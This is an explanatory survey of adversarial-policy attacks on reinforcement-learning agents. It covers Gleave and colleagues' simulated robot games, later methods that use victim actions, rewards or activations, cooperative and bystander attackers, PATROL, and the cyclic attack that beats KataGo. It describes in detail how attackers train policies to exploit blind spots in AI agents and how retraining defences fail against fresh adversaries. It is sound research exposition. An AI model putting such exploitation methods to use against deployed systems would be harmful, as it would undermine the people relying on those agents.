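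They drew each opponent in self-play at random from older versions, because training an agent only against its latest opponent let one agent get so far ahead that the other never recovered. The victims therefore had to keep beating opponents they had already met.

Bansal and colleagues had noticed a related weakness in 2017. Agents that trained for a very long time became good against their own opponent but didn't generalise to opponents from other training runs. Training three policies together and choosing the opponent at random from this pool produced better Humanoid wrestlers but made little difference to Ant wrestlers.

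### Training the adversary

The adversary also trains with PPO, but it starts from random weights. Its only reward comes at the end of a game and is positive if it wins and negative if it loses or ties. It gets no reward for standing, blocking or moving towards the victim.

Gleave and colleagues trained each adversary for 20 million steps, 1.5% to 2.9% of the victim's training, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. They trained five adversaries against each victim, using different random seeds, and reported the best one. They had also tried 100 combinations of settings on two of the games. The results therefore show what a fairly diligent attacker can achieve, and a single training run might do worse.

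Gleave told Filan that the method's success was a surprise. An untrained blocker beats the runner in fewer than 1% of games, so at first PPO has very few wins to learn from. Gleave suspects there are other adversarial policies this procedure can't find, because a random policy still loses to a capable victim after most changes.

### What the adversaries did

The table gives the percentage of games that the victim's opponent won. Where a game had several victims, the figures are for the median victim, and the normal opponent is the self-play agent that did best against that victim.

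| Game | Normal opponent | Adversary |
|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | 47% | 86% |
| Kick and Defend | 80% | 93% |
| Sumo Humans | 71% | 63% |

In "You Shall Not Pass" and "Kick and Defend", the adversary fell over, twisted its limbs into odd positions and never stood up, and the victim failed on its own. MIT Technology Review's *Reinforcement-learning AIs are vulnerable to a new kind of attack* describes a kicker that stepped sideways, stamped its feet, waved one arm and fell over while the goalie wriggled on the ground.

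A robot that falls over in Sumo Humans loses, so the adversaries instead knelt in a stable position in the middle of the ring. One victim usually fell while trying to tackle the kneeling robot, and its adversary won 87% of games. The other two adversaries won 63% and 44%, less than normal opponents did against the same victims. Gleave and colleagues had also made it possible to win without contact by changing a rule. If a robot fell before its opponent had touched it, they counted the game as a loss for that robot, whereas Bansal and colleagues had scored it as a tie.

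In Sumo Ants, no adversary won more than 12% of its games.

The attack worked best in the two games where the adversary wins if the victim doesn't reach its goal. The adversary only has to disrupt the victim, because a runner that falls over hasn't crossed the line and a kicker that wanders about hasn't scored. Gleave and colleagues tried both adversarial kickers and adversarial goalies in early Kick and Defend experiments, then concentrated on goalies, which worked better. An adversarial kicker would have to make the goalie fail and then still score, and Gleave told Filan that reinforcement learning is generally bad at finding such two-stage plans.

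The replication by Safe RL Team found the same pattern. Its adversary won 71% of games in You Shall Not Pass. Its Sumo Humans adversaries won 70%, 12% and 36% of games against the three victims, and the attack failed in Sumo Ants.

### Is the opponent merely unfamiliar?

One possible explanation is that the victim had never seen a robot flailing on the ground and would have lost to any strange opponent. Gleave and colleagues tested this with two other strange opponents. One took random actions and the other exerted no force, so both collapsed.

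These opponents won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and both versions of Sumo. The random blocker looks much like the adversary to a human viewer, but the runner went past it almost every time. This may be because the victims were already fairly familiar with robots lying on the ground, since the older versions that Bansal and colleagues drew as training opponents probably included early ones that could hardly stand. The adversary had found particular movements that the runner responded badly to.

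The evidence is weaker in Kick and Defend, where the random and motionless goalies won between 30% and 50% of games. The replication found similar results. The three kickers scored against a random goalie in only 45% to 68% of games, so they often missed an almost undefended goal. Some of the adversary's 93% win rate therefore reflects poor kicking or a general sensitivity to unusual goalies, and that rate was only 13 percentage points higher than the normal goalie's.

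### Blinding the victim

The clearest evidence of how the attack works comes from hiding the adversary from the victim. Gleave and colleagues replaced the opponent's joint positions in the victim's observation with fixed values typical of the start of a game, without retraining either agent. The table shows how often the blocker won in You Shall Not Pass.

| Blocker | Normal runner | Blinded runner |
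|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

When the runner could not see its opponent, it did much worse against a normal blocker, but its win rate against the adversary rose from 14% to 99%. Hiding the adversary would not have helped if it had been physically obstructing the runner, so its success depended almost entirely on what the runner observed.

The result also shows that the runner was using its information badly. Gleave and colleagues contrast the runner with an ideal Bayesian reasoner, which never expects to do worse by learning more because it can ignore anything unhelpful. A neural network like the runner has to learn what to ignore, and training had taught it to respond to the blocker's body. This helped against normal blockers but also let the adversary influence the runner's movements.

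Gleave and colleagues report a similar trend in the other games, but Safe RL Team could clearly reproduce the benefit of blinding only in You Shall Not Pass, where the blinded runner won 99% of its games against the adversary. In the other games, the team's blinded agents usually did badly against every opponent. The team blames the observations, which include the opponent's position relative to the victim. If those values stay constant while the victim walks, the opponent appears to walk along with it. According to Safe RL Team, Gleave and colleagues avoided this by updating the relative position as the victim moved. The replication's text and tables disagree on several win rates, so its exact figures are weaker evidence than its general finding that blinding an agent is difficult.

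### Inside the victim's network

Gleave and colleagues also looked at the victim's *activations*, the numbers its network computes between the observation and the action. For each opponent, they collected 128 activations at each of 20,000 time steps.

They then fitted a Gaussian mixture model, which describes data as a blend of bell-shaped clusters (20 in this case), to the activations from games against one normal opponent. They used it to estimate how likely new activations would be in such games. Activations from games against the adversary were the least likely, and those from games against the random opponent were slightly more likely. Activations from games against other normal opponents were almost as likely as fresh data from the original one, except in Sumo Humans, where they were as unlikely as those from games against the random opponent.

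A second method, t-SNE, plots similar activations close together on a flat map. On the map for one kicker, the adversary's points were clearly separate from the normal goalie's and more scattered than the random goalie's.

So the adversary did cause unusual activations in the victim's network. But the random blocker caused nearly the same effect, and the runner still beat that blocker more than 99% of the time. Unusual activations are therefore not enough to explain the failure.

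This also limits a defence that Gleave and colleagues suggest, in which an agent monitors its own activations and switches to a cautious policy when those activations become unlikely. The monitor might also react to a clumsy but harmless opponent or, in Sumo Humans, to any competent wrestler from another training run.

Gleave speculated to Filan that during self-play, a kicker may learn that the way a goalie faces predicts which way it will dive, and adjust its step accordingly. This normally helps, but an adversary that twists its body far beyond any normal posture could make the kicker adjust so much that it loses its balance.

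Suppose a runner leans 1 degree for every 10 degrees that a blocker raises an arm. If the blocker raises its arm 60 degrees, the runner leans 6 degrees, which may be a good dodge. But if the runner responds similarly to several of the blocker's other joints, an adversary could move them all at once so that each makes the runner lean in the same direction. FGSM exploits a linear function in the same way, by adding up many small effects.

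The victims' balance was otherwise fairly good, which suggests that they didn't fall simply because they were unsteady. Bansal and colleagues tested a wrestler trained in Sumo in simulated wind, with zeros in place of the opponent's position. Under the weakest wind they report, it stayed up for an average of 372 steps out of 500, compared with 179 for a robot trained only to walk. Still, nobody has traced the victims' failure to particular responses in the network, and Gleave described the explanation as a best guess.

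### Does a larger observation make the victim easier to attack?

Image classifiers with larger inputs tend to be more vulnerable to small perturbations. Gleave and colleagues proposed that a victim is similarly easier to attack when the adversary controls more of the numbers the victim observes. As evidence, they compared two versions of Sumo. Adversaries that controlled 24 numbers won 87%, 63% and 44% of games, while those that controlled 15 won at most 12%.

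The two robots differ in too many other ways for this comparison to settle the question. An Ant has four legs and a low centre of mass, and it can stay upright while applying a constant force to its joints. A Humanoid has to keep correcting its balance, so a few bad actions can make it fall. Gleave acknowledged this problem in the interview, and Filan suggested a better test, having an Ant wrestle a Humanoid, though the released agents had not trained for such a match.

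Ants may also give the attacker less to exploit. Bansal and colleagues suspected that a pool of opponents didn't help their Ants because the Ants behaved too similarly across training runs. If Ants have fewer distinct ways to fight, self-play may cover them better. Dimension can't be the whole explanation, because win rates in the three Humanoid games ranged from 44% to 93% with the same 24 numbers.

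In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) changed the number of dimensions without changing the body. They used Simple Push, a game in which a defender knows which of two landmarks is the target and an aggressor does not. The defender tries to stay near the target and keep the aggressor away. The attack failed in the standard version of the game.

They then added a channel through which each player sends the other a token from a fixed set at every step. The tokens don't affect movement or rewards, so a perfect player would ignore them. The attack succeeded with 50 or more tokens in the set and failed with fewer than 25.

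This is better evidence than the comparison of robots, because the physics and the task stayed the same. It also suggests that the additional numbers can make a victim vulnerable even if they aren't useful, as long as the victim's network has learned to react to them.

The victim's role mattered too. An adversarial defender earned almost twice the normal return, while an adversarial aggressor needed about 20 million steps just to match its normal counterpart. Czempin and Gleave attribute this to the aggressor having to watch the defender to find the target, which lets the defender mislead it. The defender already knows the target, so it has less reason to respond to the aggressor. How much a victim depends on its opponent's behaviour may therefore matter as much as how many numbers describe that behaviour.

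Agents with small observations can be vulnerable too. In Laser Tag, a simple grid game in which players tag each other with light beams, Czempin and Gleave found successful adversaries after fewer than 15 million training steps on average, against victims that had trained for 25 million. Results varied widely, and some victims resisted the attack.

### What self-play had missed

The runner and its normal blocker were not in a Nash equilibrium, at least when the game is scored only by wins and losses, because the blocker could raise its win rate from 47% to 86% by switching to the adversary's policy.

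Sumo allows a direct estimate of exploitability because the game is symmetric and so has a value of zero. If a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, an adversary that wins 87% of games averages at least 0.87 − 0.13 = 0.74, even if it loses all the others, so the victim's exploitability is at least 0.74. For the median victim, the adversary's 63% win rate gives a lower bound of 0.26, while the best normal opponent's 71% gives a higher lower bound of 0.42. Playing that victim against agents from other training runs was therefore enough to reveal a serious weakness.

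Gleave told Filan that when the researchers started the attack from the normal opponent's weights instead of random ones, the opponent did not improve. This suggests that self-play had settled at a local equilibrium, where gradual changes to the policy no longer helped, although a very different policy would have won far more often.

Agents with different roles, such as a runner and a blocker, can share a blind spot if they train only against each other, just as copies of one agent can. If the blocker never exploits a weakness in the runner, training does not push the runner to correct it.

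The original rewards may have added to the problem. Bansal and colleagues gave a blocker that stopped the runner 1,000 points if the blocker was still standing at the end and nothing if it had fallen. They also gave the goalie a bonus for standing, because this produced more realistic defending. These rewards discouraged self-play opponents from going to the ground, where the adversaries gained their advantage.

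As a rough calculation under the original rewards, a normal blocker that won 47% of games, always standing, would average 0.47 × 1,000 − 0.53 × 1,000 = −60 points. The adversary, which never stands, would average 0.86 × 0 − 0.14 × 1,000 = −140, so it might not have been an improvement. Its success is therefore less clear evidence that self-play failed at the task it had been set. The runner still loses 1,000 points whether or not the winning blocker is standing, and a real attacker has no reason to use the rewards that a developer chose for the training opponent.

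### Why "beats" does not give a ranking

*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls a game *transitive* if, whenever policy A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. Players in a transitive game can be ranked from strongest to weakest. Football and sumo seem roughly transitive when people play them, since professionals reliably beat amateurs.

The policies in You Shall Not Pass form a loop instead:

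| Winner | Loser | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary | Normal runner | 86% |
| Normal runner | Normal blocker | 53% |
| Normal blocker | Blinded runner | 78% |
| Blinded runner | Adversary | 99% |

The adversary blocks the normal runner much better than the normal blocker does, but it blocks the blinded runner much worse, so no single ranking of the two blockers fits both results. This conclusion doesn't depend on the normal runner's narrow win over the normal blocker.

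This matters because self-play relies on a form of transitivity. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) describes the assumption that if each new version of an agent beats the previous one, it should also beat all the versions before that. In a game with loops, an agent can keep beating its latest opponent without becoming stronger overall. Training against older versions, as Bansal and colleagues did, helps an agent keep beating them, but it doesn't prepare the agent for policies that never appeared in training, such as the adversary.

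A single narrow flaw in one policy can create a loop, even in a game without unusual rules. Gleave gave Filan the example of a perfect player modified to resign when it recognises a particular weak opponent. That opponent now beats an almost perfect player but loses to nearly everyone else. Skill may not remove such flaws, since *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports similar loops among much stronger players.

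### Retraining the victim

Gleave and colleagues also tried adversarial training. They trained the runner for another 20 million steps, as many as the adversary had received. A runner trained only against the adversary learned to beat it but forgot how to play against a normal blocker. *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (Gleave, 2020) describes a version in which half of the games were against a normal opponent, and the runner's performance against normal blockers then fell only slightly.

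The researchers next froze the retrained runner and repeated the attack with a new adversary. The table, from Gleave and colleagues' slides, shows how often each adversary won.

| Runner | First adversary | New adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 86% | 76% |
| Retrained | 11% | 88% |

Retraining almost eliminated the first adversary's advantage, but the new adversary beat the retrained runner slightly more often than the first had beaten the original, so the runner was no safer from a fresh attack, at least by win rate. A test against the first adversary alone would have suggested that the defence had worked.

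The new adversary won by tripping the runner instead of flailing on the ground nearby. Gleave takes this as a sign that the retrained runner was meaningfully more robust, since the attacker now had to interfere with it physically. Tripping is also closer to what a blocker is supposed to do, and it might work against a person too.

A developer could repeat the process, adding each new adversary to the runner's training. Each round would require another 20 million steps of training for the attacker and more for the runner, and the next attack might still succeed. Czempin and Gleave later tested the alternative of training against many different opponents from the start.

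The new adversary won 76% of its games against the original runner, even though it had never trained against that runner. The normal blocker, which had trained against it, won only 47%. This suggests that the weakness to tripping was not simply a side effect of retraining. Self-play had apparently missed an effective way of blocking, as well as the strange movements that the first adversary found.

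## Do adversarial policies work in other games and with other knowledge?

Adversarial policies also work in StarCraft II, simulated football and simulated traffic. They work even when the adversary is the victim's partner or a bystander. Attackers have improved on Gleave and colleagues' method mainly by using more information about the victim, such as its actions, rewards or network activations.

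### Rewarding moves that change the victim's action

Gleave and colleagues' adversary learned only from the result of each game. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also rewarded it for moves that change the victim's next action a lot while barely changing what the victim observes. They added this term to PPO's objective:

λ · ( ‖â − a‖₁ − ‖ô − o‖₁ ).

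Here o and a are the victim's next observation and action in a recorded game, and ô and â are the ones that would have followed if the adversary had moved differently.

The attacker can't rewind the game to find ô and â, so it trains two networks on the recordings, one to predict the victim's next observation and one to imitate the victim's policy. The gradient of the imitating network shows how strongly the victim is reacting to the adversary at each moment, and the attacker raises λ when the reaction is strong. The method needs the victim's observations and actions, but not its weights.

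In You Shall Not Pass, the only one of the four robot games that the study tested, the new adversary won about 60% of games, compared with about 50% for Gleave and colleagues' original method. It reached 50% after 11 million steps, while the original method took 20 million. In a simulated game of Pong, the new adversary won 100% of games and the original method won 90%. The improvement depended on the timing of the extra reward. With a constant λ, the adversary did no better than the original method, and with λ based on random importance scores, it won only about 40% of games.

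Both You Shall Not Pass figures are well below the 86% that Gleave and colleagues reported for the same game. That 86% came from the best of five training runs, while Wu and colleagues averaged eight runs, and a typical run is evidently much weaker than the best one.

### Lowering the victim's reward directly

A game can have a winner and a loser without being zero-sum. In StarCraft II, for example, players can earn rewards for collecting resources, which costs the opponent nothing. An adversary that maximises its own reward may learn to collect resources and leave the victim alone. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, therefore trained the adversary to maximise the difference between the two players' expected returns:

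V_adversary(s) − V_victim(s).

In a zero-sum game, the victim's value is the negative of the adversary's. The difference between the two is then twice the adversary's value, so the method offers no advantage over Gleave and colleagues'. In other games, the attacker has to know the victim's reward at every step.

The largest gain was in StarCraft II, where the new adversary won 98% of games, compared with 31% for the original method's adversary. To test how much of this success came from misleading the victim, Guo and colleagues hid the adversary from it. The blinded victim could still play well, since it won or drew 98% of games against the original method's adversary. But it won or drew only 24% against the new one, compared with 2% when it could see its opponent, so much of the new adversary's success probably came from playing StarCraft well.

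In Sumo Ants, the adversary learned to jump to the ground before touching its opponent, which counts as a draw under the game's original rules. It avoided defeat this way in about 88% of games. It learned to do this because the new objective subtracts the victim's points from its own. Suppose a player gains 1,000 points for a win and loses 1,000 for a loss or a draw. An adversary that counts only its own points has no reason to prefer a draw to a loss, but under the new objective a loss counts as −2,000 and a draw as 0. Blinding the victim made almost no difference in this game because the adversary wasn't misleading it.

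Guo and colleagues also retrained the victims on a mixture of games against adversaries and normal opponents. A StarCraft victim retrained against the original method's adversary won or drew only 4% of games against the new one. A victim retrained against the new, stronger adversary won or drew 89% of games against it and 99% against the original one. These tests did not include a fresh adversary trained against the retrained victim.

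### Predicting the victim's next move

*Imitating Opponent to Win* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2022) kept the difference in returns as the objective and gave the adversary a prediction of the victim's next action as an extra input. The prediction comes from an imitator network. Another network learns to distinguish the imitator's behaviour from the victim's, and the imitator learns to make them harder to distinguish.

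The imitator and the adversary train together because, as the adversary changes how it plays, the victim faces new situations that earlier recordings may not cover. In an enhanced version, the imitator also learns to reduce the adversary's reward, so it plays somewhat better than the victim it copies.

Bui and colleagues compared the methods on all four robot games, with 1,000 matches for each result. The table shows the percentage of matches that the victim's opponent won.

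| Game | Normal opponent | Gleave and colleagues' method | Guo and colleagues' method | Imitation | Enhanced imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 28% | 48% | 80% | 85% | 89% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 38% | 56% | 68% | 58% | 67% |
| Sumo Humans | 7% | 22% | 36% | 73% | 72% |
| Sumo Ants | 39% | 10% | 2% | 2% | 3% |

Imitation doubled the win rate in Sumo Humans but didn't raise it in You Shall Not Pass. In Sumo Ants, every adversary won less often than the normal opponent, and the three newer ones drew nearly 80% of their games. The sumo results aren't comparable with those of Gleave and colleagues, because that group had changed the rule that makes an untouched fall a draw.

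Bui and colleagues also hid the victim from the adversary. In Sumo Humans, the win rate of Guo and colleagues' method fell from 36% to 1%. The imitation method's win rate fell only from 73% to 69%, because its imitator could still see the victim. In You Shall Not Pass, hiding the runner lowered the win rate of Gleave and colleagues' method only from 56% to 48%. That adversary relied little on seeing the runner, so it was probably repeating much the same routine in every game.

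The more recent *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* uses language models to design the attacker's reward. One model writes several reward functions, the attacker trains briefly on each, and a second model picks the best as the starting point for the next round. For Sumo Humans, the rewards include bonuses for destabilising the victim. The attacker then receives extra reward in critical states, where replacing the victim's action with a random one would do the most damage.

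### Reading the victim's network

An attacker with the victim's weights still can't compute its best moves by gradient, because the effect of a move passes through the game's physics or rules. It can, however, watch the network while it plays. Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, tested this in a football simulator in which each agent controls a team of 11 players. They trained 20 victims for 50 million steps each, then trained four kinds of adversary against them:

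- a black-box adversary that saw only the game
- one that also saw the victim's action probabilities and value estimate
- one that also saw the activations in the last layer of the victim's network
- one that saw all of these

All three white-box adversaries outperformed the black-box one. The two that observed activations did best, and after 5 million steps they did as well as the black-box adversary did after 50 million.

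In principle, white-box access gave the adversary no new information. Both players observed the same screen, and the victim's activations and probabilities are a fixed function of that screen, so a black-box adversary could eventually learn to predict them. With white-box access, the adversary doesn't have to. The victim's value estimate is especially useful because one side's expected return is roughly the negative of the other's.

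Casper and colleagues argue that this favours defenders, because developers always have their own agent's weights and outside attackers usually don't. A developer could use white-box adversaries to find weaknesses with a tenth of the training.

### When the other player is a partner

In a cooperative game, both players receive the same reward, so an adversary can ruin the victim's score by ruining its own. For example, in the game below, the victim picks a row, its partner picks a column, and both receive the number shown.

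| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | −1 |

An adversary that wants to minimise the victim's reward always picks E. Every possible victim scores −1 against it, so the result reveals nothing about this particular victim, and retraining the victim can't help. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) calls this *self-sabotage*.

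They solve this by allowing only rational adversaries, whose policy must be a best response to at least one policy that a partner could play. E is never a best response, so it is ruled out. If the victim always picks A, the adversary can still pick D, which would be the right choice with a partner who picks B. The victim then scores 0, but it can guarantee an average of 0.5 against any rational partner by choosing A and B with equal probability.

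In a zero-sum game, the restriction has no effect. The adversary that hurts the victim most also earns the most for itself, so it is already a best response to the victim.

To apply this rule to neural networks, Lauffer and colleagues add a third agent, the *manipulator*, and repeat two steps:

1. The adversary plays with the manipulator and learns to maximise their shared reward.
2. The manipulator changes its own play so that what the adversary learns from it will lower the victim's score.

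For the second step, the manipulator computes gradients through the adversary's learning update. The adversary learns to cooperate well with a partner whose habits clash with the victim's, and never trains to do harm. It does a small part of its training with the victim, so that a low score doesn't simply reflect an unfamiliar partner.

They tested the method in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup in a small kitchen. A policy trained by self-play scored 240 with its usual partner and 4.6 with the rational adversary. The victim had learned a convention in which both cooks move clockwise around each other. The adversary went counterclockwise, so the two blocked each other. A well-meaning human partner could easily do the same, so this weakness matters even without an attacker.

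The method does not find every weakness. In a simpler game, players collected coloured coins without seeing each other and earned a reward for matching colours. An ordinary adversary reduced every victim's score to zero by collecting no coins. The rational adversary lowered a self-play victim's score only from 0.98 to 0.96, but a second rational attack lowered it to 0.16, so the first result alone would have wrongly suggested a robust policy. The second attack searches for a partner with whom another agent does well and the victim does badly, so it targets failures the victim could have avoided. Lauffer and colleagues also have no proof that the training always produces a rational adversary.

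### Harm from a third party

An attacker may be unable to join the victim's game as an opponent or a partner. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained agents that belong to neither side but share the victim's surroundings, such as other cars on a motorway.

These attackers have no access to the victim's rewards and observe only part of the environment. Peng and colleagues therefore reward them for damaging the victim and delaying its task, two common causes of failure. A recurrent network estimates the reward at each step from the attackers' observations. It learns only from the final outcome of each episode, adjusting its estimates until they add up to that outcome.

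| Task | Victim's win rate, no attack | Victim's win rate, attack |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II, one Marine against one | 100% | 4% |
| StarCraft II, one Colossus against 30 Zerglings | 100% | 10% |
| StarCraft II, eight Marines against eight | 95% | 8% |
| StarCraft II, mixed teams of ten | 96% | 0% |
| Motorway, three victim cars | 100% | 12% |
| Intersection, one victim car | 72% | 28% |

Each driving task had three attacking cars. A car can cause a crash or a delay by getting in the way, so these win rates don't show how often the attackers misled the victims rather than obstructed them.

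Retraining protected the victims but made them perform much worse without an attack. On one StarCraft map, the retrained team's win rate against the same attackers rose from 0% to 80%, but its win rate without an attack fell from 95% to 35%. Peng and colleagues also tried CAMP, a defence designed for perturbed observations. At the intersection, the victim with CAMP won 44% of the time under attack and 82% without one, both somewhat higher than the undefended car's win rates. In the one-against-one StarCraft task, CAMP barely helped, and the victim won 6% of the time under attack.

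### Training towards an equilibrium

In *PATROL*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2023) proposed a defence that doesn't depend on any particular adversary. They point out that alternating between training a new adversary and retraining the victim may never converge, even in simple games, just as self-play can cycle in rock-paper-scissors.

PATROL instead trains both players towards a Nash equilibrium, where no adversary can reduce a player's expected payoff below the value of the game. This guarantee may be modest, because the value can be low if the rules favour the other side.

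Peng and colleagues describe PATROL as a leader-follower (Stackelberg) game, in which the defender commits to a policy and the attacker responds. In a two-player zero-sum game where players can randomise, the minimax theorem implies that the defender has the same worst-case guarantee whether it commits first or both players choose simultaneously.

The guarantee requires exactly two players and strictly opposed rewards. Guo and colleagues had argued in 2021 that most real two-player games don't have strictly opposed rewards. The attacker must also act only through its own player. Finally, convergence is proved only for training that continues indefinitely, so a policy from a finite run may fall short.

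Peng and colleagues tested PATROL in the one-against-one StarCraft task. The protected victim won 98% of games without an attack and 82% with a neutral attacker present. When they changed the number of attackers and retrained them, the victim's win rate fell to 38%. Peng and colleagues also say the defender needs advance knowledge of the attacker's agent, whereas Guo and colleagues explicitly assume no such knowledge. A neutral attacker makes the game a contest between at least three parties, which PATROL's proof does not cover.

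## Does superhuman strength protect a Go program?

Superhuman strength has not protected Go programs from adversarial policies. KataGo, which plays far better than any human, lost 97% of its games to an adversary that amateurs can beat. Researchers have since tested three kinds of defence. Each almost always stopped the original attack, but newly trained adversaries beat all three.

The simulated robots attacked in earlier work were not especially good at their games, so they might have failed because they lacked skill. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* tests that explanation by attacking the strongest Go program publicly available at the time.

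### How KataGo chooses a move

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Stones never move. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its *liberties*. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes its stones. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is normally safe because the opponent can't fill both at once. The game ends when both players pass, and whoever controls more of the board wins, so losing one large group often decides the game.

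KataGo combines a neural network with a search. Its creator, David Wu, explains the design in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. Given a position, the network rates how plausible each next move is and estimates how likely each player is to win. The search plays out promising moves and plausible replies, and uses the network to evaluate the resulting positions.

This kind of search is a Monte Carlo tree search. Each *visit* follows one line of play to a position that the network hasn't yet evaluated, and the new evaluation updates the average for every move along the line. The number of visits per move measures how much the program searches. In its standard form, the search follows the move with the highest value of

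Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n).

Here Q is the move's average result so far, P is the probability that the network gives it, n is its number of visits, N is the total number of visits to all moves in that position, and c is a constant. Suppose the network gives one move a probability of 0.9 and another 0.001, and the search treats them as equally good so far. The search won't try the unlikely move until it has visited the likely one about 900 times. Search can correct the network's mistakes, but it is slow to try moves to which the network gives a low probability, and it relies on the same network to evaluate the positions it reaches.

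KataGo trains by self-play. Its network learns to predict the moves the search chose and the winner of each game, which makes the next round of search stronger. The main victim in the attacks was KataGo's strongest network as of June 2022. Without search, it plays about as well as a top-100 European player. The researchers estimate that with 4,096 search visits per move, it is much stronger than the best humans.

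### Training against a frozen KataGo

The attackers had grey-box access, so they could query KataGo's network but not see its weights. Their adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player. Because KataGo stayed fixed, the adversary faced a single-player problem, as in the robot games. The attackers trained it with KataGo's own method, but changed the opponent, the search and the order of training.

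The adversary played its training games against the frozen victim instead of a copy of itself. It learned only from its own turns, because the aim was to exploit the victim, not imitate it.

In self-play, a program can use its own network to predict its opponent's moves, since the opponent is the same program. An adversary that did this would wrongly expect KataGo to play like the adversary, so the researchers' *adversarial tree search* uses the victim's network on the victim's turns. A faster version samples each reply from that network's move probabilities, as if the victim did no search of its own. A more accurate version runs the victim's full search for each reply, which multiplies the computation by the victim's number of visits. This is impractical against a victim with 4,096 visits, so the researchers mostly used the faster version.

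An adversary starting with random weights would lose almost every game against a strong victim and learn little from the results. The researchers therefore trained it first against an early version of KataGo and switched to a stronger version whenever its win rate passed a threshold. Once it could beat the strongest version without search, they gradually gave the victim more visits. The adversary could also learn from lost games because its network, like KataGo's, was trained to predict which player would own each point on the board.

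Training a stronger Go player than KataGo would not reveal a specific weakness in KataGo, so the researchers tracked how much compute the adversary used and checked whether weak players could beat the adversary.

### The passing trick

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. Training it took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one V100 graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo.

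The adversary secured one corner of the board and left scattered stones in the much larger area that KataGo controlled. A human player would consider those stones dead, because KataGo could capture them whenever it needed to. KataGo passed without capturing them, and the adversary passed too, which ended the game. KataGo had trained under the Tromp-Taylor rules, which leave dead stones on the board unless a player has captured them and count an empty area that borders both colours for neither player. KataGo therefore scored nothing for the empty points around those stones, while the adversary's corner counted in full.

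Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, object that players normally remove dead stones before scoring, and that the adversary loses when they are removed. The result has little bearing on Go as people play it. But KataGo had trained under the rules by which it lost, and it could have avoided the loss by playing on.

The attack was also easy to stop. The researchers barred KataGo from passing until its only remaining moves were inside territory that would stay safe even if it kept passing. The adversary then lost all 1,000 of its games. The restriction hardly weakened KataGo, which won 456 of 1,000 games against the unrestricted version when neither used search.

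### The cyclic attack

The researchers then trained another adversary against KataGo with the passing restriction, and it found a more serious weakness. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, shows how the attack works. The adversary builds a small group, KataGo surrounds it with a ring of stones, and the adversary surrounds the ring. KataGo could easily save its stones by capturing the group inside the ring, which has few liberties, but it plays elsewhere until the adversary captures the entire ring.

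The attack did not depend on the passing restriction. The table gives the adversary's results against KataGo without it.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search helps KataGo, but ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The adversary used only 600 visits. Giving it more visits did not raise its win rate, which suggests it doesn't win by looking further ahead.

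These win rates also imply high exploitability. If the games are scored like the sumo matches and each side plays both colours equally often, a 97.3% win rate means that KataGo's exploitability at 4,096 visits is at least 0.973 − 0.027 = 0.946, out of a maximum of 1.

Training the adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, which the researchers estimated was 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) uses a higher estimate for KataGo, 21,681 GPU-days, which lowers the share to 10%.

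For most of a losing game, KataGo's network typically estimates a better than 99% chance of winning. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the adversary captures the ring. This probably explains why search helps so little. The search evaluates lines of play with the same network, so it may not reveal the danger unless a line reaches the capture.

The researchers also looked for the error inside the network. They compared its activations on a position with a ring and on the same position with one stone changed to break the ring. The activations were fairly similar in layer 25 but differed strongly in a few channels of layer 26. A later network trained on rings differed from the original in similar channels, so these channels are probably involved in the mistake.

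### Other programs and human attackers

Both adversaries beat KataGo, which beats the best professionals, but human amateurs beat both adversaries. These results form a loop like the one among the runners and blockers, so general skill at Go can't explain the adversaries' wins.

A strong human player can learn the cyclic attack. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert among the researchers, studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on the Go server KGS. Pelrine won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would almost certainly beat any opponent. Pelrine also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 visits.

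The trained adversary itself transferred poorly to other superhuman programs, winning 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Its search still used KataGo's network to predict the opponent's replies, so its predictions were often wrong. Even so, the adversary loses to amateurs, and a player that weak would normally win none of these games.

People adapt to a new opponent more easily, and they have used the cyclic attack to beat both programs as well as Sai, FineArt and Golaxy. The low transfer rates therefore understate how common the weakness is. FineArt and Golaxy are closed-source, so keeping their weights secret did not protect them from an attack that people had learned from an open-source program.

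### Two other tests of Go programs

*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Bard and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar attack developed at about the same time. Its search also takes the opponent's replies from the opponent's own policy. The paper uses the attack to find a lower bound on exploitability in games too large for an exact calculation.

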